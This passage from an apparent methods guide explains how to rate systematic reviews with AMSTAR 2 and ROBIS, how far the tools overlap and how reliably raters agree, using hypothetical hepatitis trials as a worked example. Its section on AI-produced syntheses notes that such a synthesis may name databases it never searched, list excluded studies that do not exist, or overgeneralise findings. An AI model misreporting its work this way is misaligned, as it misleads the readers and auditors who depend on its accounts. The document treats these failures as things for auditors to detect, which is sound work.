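| 3.2 | Does the review describe the studies well enough for readers to interpret the results? | Yes |
| 3.3 | Did the team collect all the results that the synthesis needed? | Yes, from all twelve trials |
| 3.4 | Did the team formally assess the studies' risk of bias by suitable criteria? | Yes, and it noticed the missing patients |
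| 3.5 | Did the team guard against errors in that assessment? | Yes, two people judged each trial |
| 4.1 | Does the synthesis include all the studies it should? | Yes, all twelve |
| 4.2 | Did the team carry out its planned analyses or explain any changes? | Yes |
| 4.3 | Was the method of synthesis appropriate for these studies? | Yes, a weighted average |
| 4.4 | Was heterogeneity minimal, or did the synthesis address it? | Yes, with a separate analysis of patients whom earlier treatment had failed |
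| 4.5 | Are the findings robust? | Yes, they do not depend on any one trial |
| 4.6 | Were biases in the studies minimal, or did the synthesis address them? | No, the team only discussed them |

Domain 3 is of low concern. Question 3.4 has no fixed list of flaws the team must have checked for. If the team used an accepted tool designed for trials, such as Cochrane's, the answer is "yes". Otherwise the rater has to judge whether the team's criteria would have caught the important problems. Item 9 of AMSTAR 2 does not list dropout, but a rater who knows that it matters in hepatitis trials can answer "no" to question 3.4 if the team ignored it.

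For question 4.1, the rater compares the number of studies in the review with the number in the meta-analysis. Any difference needs an explanation. A trial's investigators may have measured the cure rate but not reported it because the result was disappointing, or the review team may have deliberately left out an awkward result. Anyone can count the studies, but judging the explanation may take expertise.

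A review can get a low rating on question 4.3 for adding up the participants of all its studies and comparing the totals. In the user guide, Whiting and colleagues criticise a 1999 meta-analysis on circumcision and HIV for this mistake. Two imaginary hepatitis trials show why the mistake is serious. In a trial of mild cases, 80 of 100 patients on triple therapy clear the virus (80%), against 280 of 400 on dual therapy (70%). In a trial of severe cases, 120 of 400 clear it on triple therapy (30%), against 20 of 100 on dual therapy (20%). Triple therapy is ten percentage points better in both trials, but the combined totals are 200 of 500 (40%) on triple therapy and 300 of 500 (60%) on dual therapy, so triple therapy appears to be 20 points worse.

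A review's findings must hold up for it to get "yes" on question 4.5, so running extra analyses is not enough. If we again weight the twelve hepatitis trials equally, the estimate stays between 19.6 and 21.8 whichever trial the team leaves out, which is fairly stable. Without the two null trials, it would be 24 whichever remaining trial the team left out, which looks even more robust but is further from the truth.

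The first team gets "no" on question 4.6 because it only warned readers that the trials had left out patients who quit, and Whiting and colleagues specify that a discussion alone earns "no". The team could have earned "yes" by reanalysing the trials with everyone who dropped out counted as uncured, if the trial reports gave the numbers. Leaving these patients out biases every trial in the same direction, so a high concern about domain 4 seems right.

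### How a review can recover in phase 3

In phase 3 the rater lists the concerns from phase 2 and answers three more questions:

- A. Did the authors address all of these concerns when they interpreted the findings?
- B. Did they consider how relevant the included studies are to the review question?
- C. Did they avoid emphasising results because they were statistically significant?

The rater then judges the review as a whole to be at low, high or unclear risk of bias. One criterion for this judgement is whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The user guide mentions this question, but it is not among the printed ones.

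The first hepatitis team gets "yes" on question A because it gave a warning. If it also does well on B and C, its review is at low risk of bias despite the high concern about its synthesis. The second team has the same 21 answers in phase 2 but gave no warning, so it gets "no" on question A and its review is at high risk of bias.

Whiting and colleagues extend this leniency to gaps in the search. In their example, a team may have missed relevant studies because it used a search filter. The team can still get "yes" on question A if it acknowledges this limitation and discusses how it could have affected the findings.

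Suppose instead that a team searches only in English, misses the two null trials and reports a benefit of 24, with a warning that trials in other languages might show less. Under the rules of phase 3, its review could still be at low risk of bias. This is harder to defend than the leniency towards the first team, which knew about the flaw and which way it pushed the result. Readers would still get the wrong number, and nobody would have learned what the missing trials found. An auditor who cares about completeness should report the concern about domain 2 next to the overall rating.

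Question B concerns how far the findings apply. If all twelve trials had excluded patients with cirrhosis, the authors would need to consider this before recommending triple therapy for every adult with hepatitis C.

Question C guards against slanted reporting, which is easy to produce without a false statement. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a result at least as extreme would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. Suppose a team examines ten unrelated outcomes and triple therapy affects none of them. The chance that at least one result is significant anyway is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team builds its abstract around that one outcome, the abstract is misleading.

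A review can pass question C and still be rated at high risk of bias because of other problems. The review of endoscopic ultrasound passed because the reviewers had emphasised their main analysis rather than a secondary result that happened to look good. But they called the test excellent without mentioning any of the weaknesses that Whiting and colleagues found in all four domains, and the overall rating was high risk.

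Whiting and colleagues recommend that two people rate each review, or at least that a second person check the first one's work. As with AMSTAR 2, raters should not turn the answers into a score. A rater who only wants to weed out biased reviews may stop at the first high concern. This fits poorly with phase 3, because the rater stops before finding out whether the authors dealt with the problem. The University of Bristol's *Resources* page has a recorded training session with a worked assessment, along with templates for presenting the ratings.

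### How far the two tools overlap

Several groups have tried to match the items of the two tools. Lunny and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, compared all 24 ROBIS questions with the 16 AMSTAR 2 items. They found no counterpart for nine of the ROBIS questions or for three of the AMSTAR 2 items, which cover excluded studies (item 7), the funding of the included studies (item 10) and the reviewers' own conflicts of interest (item 16).

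In an earlier comparison, *Similarities, reliability and gaps in assessing the quality of conduct of systematic reviews*, Swierz, Storman and colleagues (2021) compared only the 21 phase 2 questions of ROBIS with the 16 items of AMSTAR 2. They matched 26 of the 37 items (70%), leaving seven ROBIS questions and four AMSTAR 2 items unmatched. The table shows how the two results relate.

| Items | 2021 comparison | 2025 comparison |
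|---|---|---|
| AMSTAR 2 items 7, 10 and 16 | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| AMSTAR 2 item 3 (choice of study designs) | No counterpart | Matched |
| ROBIS questions 1.2, 1.5, 3.3, 3.5, 4.1 and 4.2 | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| ROBIS question 1.4 (limits on study characteristics) | No counterpart | Matched |
| ROBIS question 2.4 (limits on the search) | Matched | No counterpart |
| ROBIS question A (addressing the concerns) | Not compared | Matched |
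| ROBIS questions B and C (relevance, significance) | Not compared | No counterpart |

Most of the differences depend on how closely two items must resemble each other to count as a match. Swierz and colleagues considered pairing item 3 with question 1.4, as an earlier study had done, but decided that explaining a choice of study designs is different from making an appropriate one. In their conclusions, Lunny and colleagues list the choice of study designs among the topics unique to AMSTAR 2, but they leave it out of their count of three unmatched items.

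A third comparison, in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023), pairs AMSTAR 2 item 7, on the list of excluded studies, with ROBIS question 4.1. The match is poor because question 4.1 concerns studies that the team accepted but whose results are missing from the synthesis, while item 7 concerns studies that the team read and rejected. A ROBIS rater can finish the assessment without looking for a list of rejected studies. According to all three comparisons, ROBIS has no question on study funding or reviewers' conflicts of interest, and AMSTAR 2 does not cover whether two people assessed the studies' risk of bias.

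Swierz and colleagues also looked for topics that both tools leave out. Neither tool has an item on how certain readers should be about each outcome, or on whether the review gives results in absolute terms. For example, a review might state that triple therapy makes a cure 50% more likely. That could mean 60 cures in a hundred instead of 40, or 3 instead of 2, and a review that did not say which could still get top ratings from both tools.

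### When the overall ratings disagree

Lunny and colleagues had volunteers rate 200 reviews with both tools. Eighteen of the reviews (9%) received a favourable rating on one tool (high or moderate on AMSTAR 2, low risk on ROBIS) and an unfavourable rating on the other. The rest of the breakdown can be calculated from the totals they report for each tool.

| | ROBIS: low risk | ROBIS: high risk |
|---|---|---|
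| AMSTAR 2: high or moderate | 37 | 17 |
| AMSTAR 2: low or critically low | 1 | 145 |

ROBIS gave the harsher verdict in 17 of the 18 cases where the tools disagreed. The 9% disagreement rate makes the tools look more interchangeable than they are, because most of the agreement comes from poor reviews that failed on both. Of the 54 reviews that did well on AMSTAR 2, 17 (almost a third) were at high risk of bias according to ROBIS. The sample contained an unusually large share of Cochrane reviews, so the exact proportion may not hold elsewhere.

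Lunny and colleagues attribute the opposite verdicts to the items that only one tool contains. In 12 of the 18 reviews the authors had not explained their choice of study designs, and in seven they had not reported who funded the studies. These omissions can't explain much of the disagreement, because both are non-critical in AMSTAR 2 and can only lower a review from high to moderate, which still counts as favourable here.

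A more likely cause is that ten of the 18 reviews did not report on restrictions in their eligibility criteria, which ROBIS covers in questions 1.4 and 1.5. Even this may depend on the raters. Whiting and colleagues advise answering "yes" if the criteria are detailed and the authors mention no restrictions, so a rater who marks reviews down for not mentioning restrictions will rate more of them as high risk than one who follows the user guide.

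### Which tool to use

ROBIS is the better choice when the main worry is a slanted conclusion. AMSTAR 2 covers part of this in item 13, which would catch the second hepatitis team, but a rater could apply all 16 items to a review that promoted one lucky result out of ten without having to mention that selection. ROBIS is also the better choice when the review's question may differ from the reader's, or when the review covers something other than an intervention's effects, such as how accurately a blood test detects hepatitis C. Penny Whiting, first author of the ROBIS paper, told researchers that the tool may suit further types of review if they modify phase 1, according to a note that Lunny and colleagues reproduce.

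AMSTAR 2 is better for someone who wants a step-by-step checklist with a published rule for the overall rating. It is also quicker to complete, and its item on excluded studies gives an auditor something concrete to follow up. Only AMSTAR 2 has items on funding. If the maker of triple therapy had paid for all twelve hepatitis trials, only an AMSTAR 2 rater would have to check whether the review reported it.

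Lunny and colleagues found the wording of both AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS so vague that they had to write decision rules (conventions for answering an unclear item). ROBIS also leaves raters to decide what level of concern their answers justify. The same researchers include a comparison that describes the ROBIS guidance as leaving little room for personal interpretation, unlike that of AMSTAR 2, but this description isn't a good reason for inexperienced raters to choose ROBIS.

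An auditor worried about both missing studies and slant can complete one tool and add a few questions. For a review of treatments, one option is to use AMSTAR 2 and add questions B and C from ROBIS. For other reviews, the auditor can use ROBIS and also ask for the list of excluded studies and the sources of funding. The auditor should report the extra answers separately, because neither tool's overall rating was designed to include them.

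## How far raters agree

Two people who rate the same review with the same checklist often give different answers. One may overlook a supplement, or they may interpret a vague question differently. If such differences are common, a rating depends partly on the rater, and a client who pays for only one rating can't know whether a second rater would agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that two people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Two other measures, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, correct for this with the same formula:

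(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement, Pₑ. Kappa assumes that each rater answers at random, in the proportions that the rater actually used. If one rater answers "yes" for a share *a* of the reviews and the other for a share *b*, then Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For AC1, Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of *a* and *b*. AC1's Pₑ is 0.5 when "yes" and "no" are equally common and close to zero when nearly all the answers are the same. The reasoning is that raters who give almost every review the same answer are probably not guessing.

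Suppose two raters check 100 reviews for a list of excluded studies.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 2 | 4 |
| Rater A: no | 4 | 90 |

Raw agreement is 92%. Each rater says "yes" to 6 reviews and "no" to 94, which gives:

- Kappa: Pₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, so kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.
- AC1: Pₑ = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

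Researchers usually call agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. By these labels, the same 200 answers show fair agreement on kappa and almost perfect agreement on AC1.

Both figures are correct. Kappa is low because both raters passed only two of the ten reviews that at least one of them passed. AC1 is high because they both failed 90 reviews. For an auditor who expects most syntheses to fail and wants to identify the few that pass, kappa is more useful than AC1, and the four numbers in the table are more useful still.

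If the raters had instead both said "yes" to 46 reviews, both said "no" to 46 and disagreed on the other eight, four each way, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. The gap between the two measures therefore depends on how unevenly the answers are divided between "yes" and "no". In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny and colleagues say AC1 is typically 0.10 to 0.20 higher than kappa, but when they convert another team's AC1 values into kappas, they subtract 0.24 from the ROBIS figures and 0.09 from the AMSTAR 2 figures. No fixed conversion can be right, since the gap is 0.62 in the first example and zero in the second. Two studies of agreement are comparable only if they used the same measure on similar mixtures of good and bad reviews.

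Some coefficients published as inter-rater reliability measure agreement between the two checklists, not between raters. Swierz and colleagues report AC1 values above 0.8 for six comparisons, but they compared the final AMSTAR 2 answers with the final ROBIS answers, after the raters had settled their differences.

### Agreement on AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

The developers of AMSTAR 2, Shea and colleagues, published the most favourable results. They had three pairs of raters apply the tool to 54 reviews. One pair had helped to develop it and rated 20 reviews on various treatments. The other two pairs were experienced outsiders who used it in their ordinary work. One of these pairs rated 14 reviews about preventing medication errors, and the other rated 20 about treating Parkinson's disease without drugs. All six raters had the user guide, worked alone and did not try to reach consensus.

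Shea and colleagues calculated 50 kappas, of which 46 were moderate or better and 39 were good or better. The developers agreed with each other no more than the outsiders did, which is encouraging for anyone who has only the user guide. However, these kappas are for single items, and a client usually sees the overall rating.

*Comparison of AMSTAR 2 with ROBIS in systematic reviews*, by Pieper, Puljak and colleagues, found less agreement. Four raters assessed 30 reviews that covered both randomised and non-randomised studies, always applying AMSTAR 2 before ROBIS. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters. After 12 reviews, the median kappa was 0.49 for the AMSTAR 2 items, while the four ROBIS domains ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, by Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021),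 cites the final kappas for the overall ratings of all 30 reviews as 0.30 for AMSTAR 2 and 0.28 for ROBIS. Raters agreed more on the AMSTAR 2 items than on the ROBIS domains in the first 12 reviews, but about equally on the overall ratings of all 30.

Shea and colleagues found that their raters agreed about as well on non-randomised studies as on trials for items 9 and 11, which cover risk of bias and meta-analysis. The non-randomised studies may therefore not explain the lower figures.

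Perry and colleagues also ran their own test, in which three raters applied both tools to 31 reviews of complementary medicine, 15 on fibromyalgia and 16 on colic in babies. They measured agreement with AC1 for most AMSTAR 2 items. For the rest, and for all the ROBIS questions, they used AC2, a variant that gives partial credit for near misses such as "yes" against "partial yes". Median agreement was 0.61 for both tools, and agreement on the overall ROBIS rating was 0.45.

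The equal medians overstate agreement on ROBIS relative to AMSTAR 2. Near misses counted as partial agreement on every ROBIS question, but on only five AMSTAR 2 items. Perry and colleagues also treated "no information" as a missing answer. At least one rater chose it in 159 of 734 comparisons (each covering one question about one review), and all three chose it in only ten. In the other 149, a fifth of the total, the raters disagreed about whether the paper contained enough information to answer, and the coefficients do not count this as disagreement. The "no information" option, which AMSTAR 2 lacks, is therefore less of an advantage than it seems.

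The raters also compared notes after every five reviews, so their ratings probably became more alike. One of them had helped develop ROBIS, and another had written two of the reviews.

### How much depends on the pair

Most studies of agreement use two raters, so they don't show whether another pair would have agreed as well. In *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* (Pieper, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), five people applied the original AMSTAR to 16 reviews on occupational health, half of them from Cochrane. Across the ten possible pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.69, with a median of 0.52, and raw agreement ranged from 82% to 98%. On the question about the literature search, one pair agreed perfectly, while two other pairs had a kappa of only 0.18.

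A smaller study might have used only one of these pairs. *External Validation of a Measurement Tool to Assess Systematic Reviews (AMSTAR)* used two assessors and 42 reviews, and found kappas above 0.75 on nine of the 11 items. Those assessors may have been unusually well matched, or their reviews, all on stomach acid and related diseases, may have been easier to rate.

Experience did not obviously help the five raters. The two who agreed most often had appraised the fewest reviews beforehand. When the group settled its final answers, it overruled the rater who had appraised the most reviews (about 100) on 38 of 176 answers, more than for any other rater. Pairs who had worked together for years agreed no better than strangers. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, but a client shouldn't assume that two experienced raters will agree.

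In a later study of the newer tools, agreement also varied widely between pairs of raters. Gates, Gates and colleagues (2018) set out the plan in *Evaluation of the reliability, usability, and applicability of AMSTAR, AMSTAR 2*. Two raters at each of three centres, in Canada, Portugal and Germany, would assess the same 30 reviews of randomised trials, drawn at random from a larger sample. *The reliability, usability, and applicability of tools to appraise quality* (2020), a conference abstract of the results, reports that agreement within pairs on the overall AMSTAR 2 rating ranged from an AC1 of 0.05, hardly better than chance, to perfect agreement. For ROBIS the range was 0.47 to 0.96.

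### The questions that divide raters

Raters agree most when they only have to check whether something is in the paper. In the study by Perry and colleagues, agreement on AMSTAR 2 was highest for item 7 on the list of excluded studies (0.97), item 2 on the protocol (0.93) and item 10 on the funding of the included studies (0.84).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because AC1 and AC2 tend to be high when nearly all reviews get the same rating. In the final ratings, 28 of the 31 reviews got "no" on item 7 and 29 got "no" on item 10. The 2017 study of the original AMSTAR provides better evidence, since it used kappa and half its reviews came from Cochrane, where reviews usually have published protocols. All ten pairs of raters agreed perfectly about the protocol, and the average kappa for the lists of studies was 0.78.

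Raters disagree more on questions that use words such as "satisfactory", "adequate" and "robust". The table lists some of the questions on which raters in the 2021 study disagreed most, with the likely reasons.

| Question | Agreement found by Perry and colleagues | Why raters differ |
|---|---|---|
| AMSTAR 2, item 14 (heterogeneity) | 0.19 | "Satisfactory" has no definition, and a half-hearted explanation can't earn "partial yes" |
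| AMSTAR 2, item 16 (reviewers' conflicts of interest) | 0.34 | There is no "partial yes" for authors who disclose a conflict without explaining how they managed it |
| AMSTAR 2, item 8 (description of studies) | 0.39 | Raters set their own threshold for "adequate detail" |
| AMSTAR 2, item 13 (bias in the interpretation) | 0.52 | The authors may discuss bias for one outcome and ignore it for another |
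| AMSTAR 2, item 3 (choice of study designs) | 0.55 | Many authors state that they included only trials, and some raters accept this as an explanation |
| ROBIS, question 4.4 (heterogeneity) | 0.18 | "Minimal" and "addressed" both need a judgement, and either one is enough for "yes" |
| ROBIS, question 4.5 (robust findings) | 0.22 | The question is hard to answer if the review has no meta-analysis |
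| ROBIS, question A (whether the authors addressed the concerns) | 0.28 | The answer depends on the concerns that each rater has already listed, so earlier disagreements carry over |

Items 13 and 11 are the critical AMSTAR 2 items with the lowest agreement. Perry and colleagues write that every critical item except 13 reached substantial agreement, but their table gives 0.54 for item 11, on the methods of the meta-analysis. Item 4, on the search, reached 0.66 in their study. The four raters who compared the tools on mixed reviews had only slight or poor agreement on item 4, and the five raters who used the original AMSTAR also found its search question difficult. Disagreement on item 4 matters for an audit of completeness because it is the main AMSTAR 2 question about whether a team searched thoroughly enough.

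Pieper and colleagues distinguish two causes of disagreement. Sometimes a rater misses information, for example by not opening the supplement where the hepatitis team listed its excluded trials. At other times both raters read the same passage but interpret it differently. One rater may accept the first hepatitis team's warning of a probable overestimate as enough for "yes" on item 13, while another wants the team to discuss each trial.

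Another reader can catch the first kind of error, but the second kind needs a decision rule, such as "answer 'yes' to item 13 only if the authors state which way the bias probably pushed the result". With that rule, both raters would give the first hepatitis team a "yes".

### How small errors change the overall rating

AMSTAR 2's overall rating depends on the number of critical flaws, so a rater who is usually right about single items can still give a review the wrong rating. Suppose a review has no critical flaws and a rater judges each of the seven critical items correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The rater has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of getting all seven right and a 37% chance (7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶) of finding exactly one false flaw, which makes the rating low. In the remaining 15% of cases, the rater finds two or more false flaws and rates the review critically low.

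| Accuracy on each critical item | No false flaws | One false flaw (low) | More than one (critically low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 95% | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 99% | 93% | 7% | Under 1% |

An accuracy of 90% is pessimistic but not absurd. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers, which matches the raw agreement of the pair that agreed least in the 2017 study. The median pair agreed on 88%, which implies an accuracy of about 94% under the same assumptions. At that accuracy, a rater would find no false flaws in a sound review 63% of the time.

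The seven items also differ in difficulty. If the rater never errs on the protocol or the list of excluded studies and is right 90% of the time on the other five, the review receives no false flaws 59% of the time. Errors probably cluster as well, because a strict rater tends to be strict throughout. More reviews would then receive no false flaws, but the rest would tend to receive several at once.

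The same error rate lowers the ratings of good reviews far more often than it raises those of bad ones. If a hepatitis review has no protocol and no list of excluded studies, a rater with 90% accuracy on every critical item still rates it critically low 88% of the time, because missing a flaw raises the rating only if the rater doesn't wrongly flag another item.

They also make it harder to agree on good reviews. Two such raters would give the flawed review the same rating 79% of the time, but would agree on the sound review only 39% of the time, even if we treat high and moderate as a single level. A study in which most reviews are poor can therefore make the overall rating look more dependable than it would be for a good synthesis. In Perry and colleagues' sample, for example, 25 of the 31 reviews were rated critically low.

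### Whether consensus solves the problem

A defender of the checklists could reply that nobody should rely on one rater working without rules. Shea and colleagues did not expect perfect agreement, and they recommend that raters discuss their differences and consult experts if necessary.

In theory, a second rater can greatly reduce errors, but the benefit depends on how well the two raters resolve their disagreements. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items, both are wrong on 1% and they disagree on 18%. If discussion always settles disagreements correctly, their joint accuracy is 99%, and the chance that a sound review is given no false flaws rises from 48% to 93%. If discussion is no better than tossing a coin, they also get half of the disputed items wrong, which brings their joint error rate to 10%, the same as for one rater alone.

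Real discussions presumably fall somewhere in between. In the 2017 study, the group overruled the senior researcher who had proposed the project less often than it overruled the others. Pieper and colleagues note that this may reflect expertise, but they can't rule out the influence of rank.

Decision rules produce agreement only among people who use the same ones. One team may require a discussion of each trial for "yes" on item 13, while another accepts a general warning. Each team will be consistent, but the two will disagree about the first hepatitis review.

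The study by Gates and colleagues tests both remedies. The raters at each centre practised on four reviews, discussed their differences with a methods expert and wrote their own decision rules if they needed any. They then rated the 30 reviews separately and agreed on final answers, and the expert decided where they could not agree. If this process reliably led to the right answers, the three centres should have reached nearly the same ratings.

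*Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent* (2020) reports the results, but the table's figures for overall ratings within centres come from the conference abstract, which has slightly different item counts.

| | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|
| Items with at least substantial agreement, between individual raters | 9 of 16 | 12 of 24 |
| Items with at least substantial agreement, between centres after consensus | 12 of 16 | 7 of 24 |
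| AC1 for the overall rating, between raters at the same centre | 0.05 to 1.00 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| AC1 for the overall rating, between centres after consensus | 0.58 to 0.74 | −0.21 to 0.56 |

For AMSTAR 2, more items reached substantial agreement after raters at each centre agreed on joint answers, and no two centres differed as much on the overall rating as the two individual raters who disagreed most. For ROBIS, agreement fell after consensus. Raters at the same centre agreed reasonably well, but their joint answers often differed from those of the other centres, probably because each centre developed its own way of reading the questions and turning answers into levels of concern.

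Raters often disagreed even with AMSTAR 2. The chance term in AC1 cannot exceed 1/*q* when there are *q* possible ratings, so the coefficient gives a range for raw agreement. With four possible ratings, an AC1 of 0.58 means that two centres gave the same rating to between 58% and 69% of the reviews. They disagreed on about a third of the reviews or more, although the teams were trained researchers who had talked through every difference. For ROBIS, with three possible ratings, an AC1 of −0.21 means that the two centres that differed most gave the same rating to fewer than one review in five.

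With only 30 reviews, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.85 for the AC1 of 0.58, and from −0.55 to 0.13 for the AC1 of −0.21. Each centre also wrote its own rules, so the study can't show how well they would have agreed under shared ones. Agreement may be higher with shared rules, since Lunny and colleagues attribute part of the high agreement among their trained volunteers to detailed common guidance.

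A client comparing several AI-produced syntheses should have the same team rate all of them, or give every team the same written rules. If one auditor rates a synthesis moderate and another auditor rates a different synthesis low, the difference may come entirely from how they read item 13.

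## Applying the items to an AI-produced synthesis

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS were written for reviews carried out by people. Item 5 of AMSTAR 2, for example, requires two people to select the studies. A rater with an AI-produced synthesis has to decide whether two runs of a language model meet this requirement, and both tools are too old to offer guidance. Raters who decide for themselves will probably disagree even more than they do about human reviews, so an auditor needs decision rules for the items that AI affects.

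### Which items change

The table sorts all 40 items of the two tools by how AI authorship affects them. The sorting isn't part of either tool, and some placements are debatable.

| Effect of AI authorship | AMSTAR 2 items | ROBIS questions |
|---|---|---|
| The item carries over unchanged | 1, 3, 8, 10 to 15 | 1.2 to 1.5, 3.2, 4.1, 4.3 to 4.6, A, B, C |
| The item needs a new reading | 2, 5, 6, 9, 16 | 1.1, 2.5, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5, 4.2 |
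| The text alone cannot settle the answer | 4, 7 | 2.1 to 2.4, 3.3 |

Only three of the seven critical AMSTAR 2 items (11, 13 and 15) apply unchanged to an AI-produced synthesis, so the overall rating depends heavily on how the auditor handles the other four.

An item carries over if the rater can judge it from the text alone or by comparing the text with the studies it cites, because then it doesn't matter who wrote the text. For example, the rater can check whether the question contains the four parts of PICO, whether the description of a hepatitis trial matches the trial report, and whether an explanation of heterogeneity is sound. The statistical items also carry over if the synthesis gives each trial's result, because anyone with the right software can then repeat the calculation.

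Some of these items still deserve extra time. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI, cites research in which model-written summaries of science were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. A hepatitis synthesis might report a benefit found in previously untreated adults as a benefit for "patients with hepatitis C", which is a problem for question B of ROBIS. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a similar set of guidelines for software engineering, warns that models may favour the results most papers report and ignore minority findings. A rater should therefore look closely at how the synthesis treats the two null trials.

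### Items that need a new reading

A protocol shows that a team chose its methods before it saw the results. For an AI-produced synthesis, the closest equivalent is a dated copy of the prompt and the plan that the system followed. Moghaddam and Alipour want the protocol to include an appendix on AI methods that lists the model and its version, the prompts, the tests the model must pass, the rules for human oversight and the stopping conditions.

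A date is not enough, however, because rerunning an AI system takes so little effort. An operator could run the same dated prompt ten times and publish the version with the most convenient answer, which would be far too much work for a human team. One reasonable decision rule for item 2 is to give "partial yes" for a dated prompt and plan that contain everything AMSTAR 2 normally requires at that level. A "yes" would also require the rest of AMSTAR 2's normal criteria for "yes" and a list of every run.

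Even a genuine plan may be influenced by knowledge of the results. The hepatitis trials may have been in a model's training data, so a planning agent could set a minimum trial size that happens to exclude the disappointing ones. Human experts often know the trials too. In both cases, the rater should ask whether each limit makes sense for the question.

Item 16, on conflicts of interest, should cover both the developer and the operator. The operator chose the question, the prompt and the version to publish, and the developer influenced which sources the system could access. The statement "The authors declare no competing interests" is uninformative if the author is a language model and the operator works for the maker of triple therapy. Moghaddam and Alipour's checklist includes relationships with vendors, paid subscriptions and model licences.

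For AMSTAR 2 item 9, on the risk of bias in the included studies, the rater needs to know whether the model read the full papers or only the abstracts, because a trial's abstract may not mention that the analysis excluded patients who dropped out. The rater also needs to know whether a person approved the model's judgements.

AMSTAR 2 items 5 and 6, on duplicate study selection and data extraction, are the hardest to apply to an AI-produced synthesis, because the benefit of a second reader depends on that reader making different mistakes from the first.

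### Why two runs are not two screeners

Suppose 100 studies are eligible for a review and two screeners each miss 10 of them. The review keeps any study that at least one screener accepts. If the screeners' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the 10 studies that the first missed, so together they miss one study, or 1% of those eligible.

Now suppose the screeners are two runs of the same model. Each run still misses 10 studies, but the second run repeats 80% of the first run's misses, perhaps because both misread the same kind of abstract. Together they miss 8% of the studies (0.10 × 0.80). The 80% is an assumption, and the table shows how the result changes with it.

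| Share of the first run's misses that the second run repeats | Eligible studies that both runs miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 100% (identical runs) | 10% |

For the twelve hepatitis trials, a joint miss rate of 1% means losing about one trial in every eight reviews, and a rate of 8% means losing about one per review.

High agreement makes the problem look smaller than it is. The independent screeners disagree on 18 of the 100 eligible studies, so their raw agreement is 82%. The two runs disagree on only four, so they agree on 96%, but they lose eight times as many studies. For item 5, AMSTAR 2 accepts 80% agreement on a sample. Both pairs would meet that threshold, the two runs more easily.

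Human screeners also make mistakes, and their mistakes can overlap because a vague abstract may mislead anyone. In the trial reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. At that 13% miss rate, two screeners would together miss just under 2% of the relevant studies if their errors were independent. The real figure depends on how much their errors overlap, as it does for a model.

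A sensible rule is to answer "no" to items 5 and 6 when the second reader is the same model with the same prompt. Two models from different companies, as in LUMEN, are better, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, so an auditor should ask for evidence that they make different mistakes. Having a person independently check the records the model rejected comes closest to the original requirement.

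The same reasoning applies to extraction. If a model reads the wrong column of a table, a second run may repeat the error. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend that a person check every number that enters a meta-analysis against the source. They cite an evaluation in which some models copied means and standard deviations from trial reports correctly only 24% to 56% of the time, depending on the model and the variable.

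### Items that the text cannot settle

A synthesis can name databases that the system never searched. Its list of excluded studies can include studies that the system never screened or that don't exist. An auditor therefore can't answer AMSTAR 2 items 4 and 7, or most of the ROBIS questions about the search, from the text alone.

AMSTAR 2 requires independent proof of the protocol, and an auditor can require the same for the search and the exclusions. For the search, the proof would be a log with the exact search strings, the dates and the number of records each database returned. Someone with access to the database can repeat one of the searches in a few minutes and see whether the number is plausible. For the exclusions, the proof would be an entry that the system wrote for each study when it decided to reject it.

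Without these logs, an AMSTAR 2 rater who follows this rule answers "no", while a ROBIS rater can answer "no information". Even with the logs, a rater has to open the trial reports to answer ROBIS question 3.3, on whether the review collected all the results it needed, as with a human review.

### Rating an invented report

In this example, someone asks a deep research tool whether triple therapy works better than dual therapy for adults with hepatitis C. The tool writes a clear report that cites nine of the twelve trials. Eight of those nine found a benefit of 24 more cures per hundred patients, and one found no difference. The report does not calculate a pooled estimate, but it is better than many because it offers a reason for the null result and warns about the patients who dropped out. The table shows its AMSTAR 2 results, with asterisks marking the critical items.

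| Item | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Yes | The opening paragraph contains all four parts of PICO |
| 2*. Protocol | No | The operator saved the prompt, but it contains no search strategy or inclusion criteria |
| 3. Study designs | No | The report uses only trials and does not explain why |
| 4*. Search | No | The report mentions PubMed and "other sources" but gives no search terms |
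| 5. Duplicate selection | No | The tool selected the studies once |
| 6. Duplicate extraction | No | The tool extracted the figures once |
| 7*. Excluded studies | No | There is no list |
| 8. Description of studies | Partial yes | A table gives the patients, treatments and outcomes, but not the length of follow-up |
| 9*. Risk of bias | No | The report calls some trials "high quality" without saying how it judged them |
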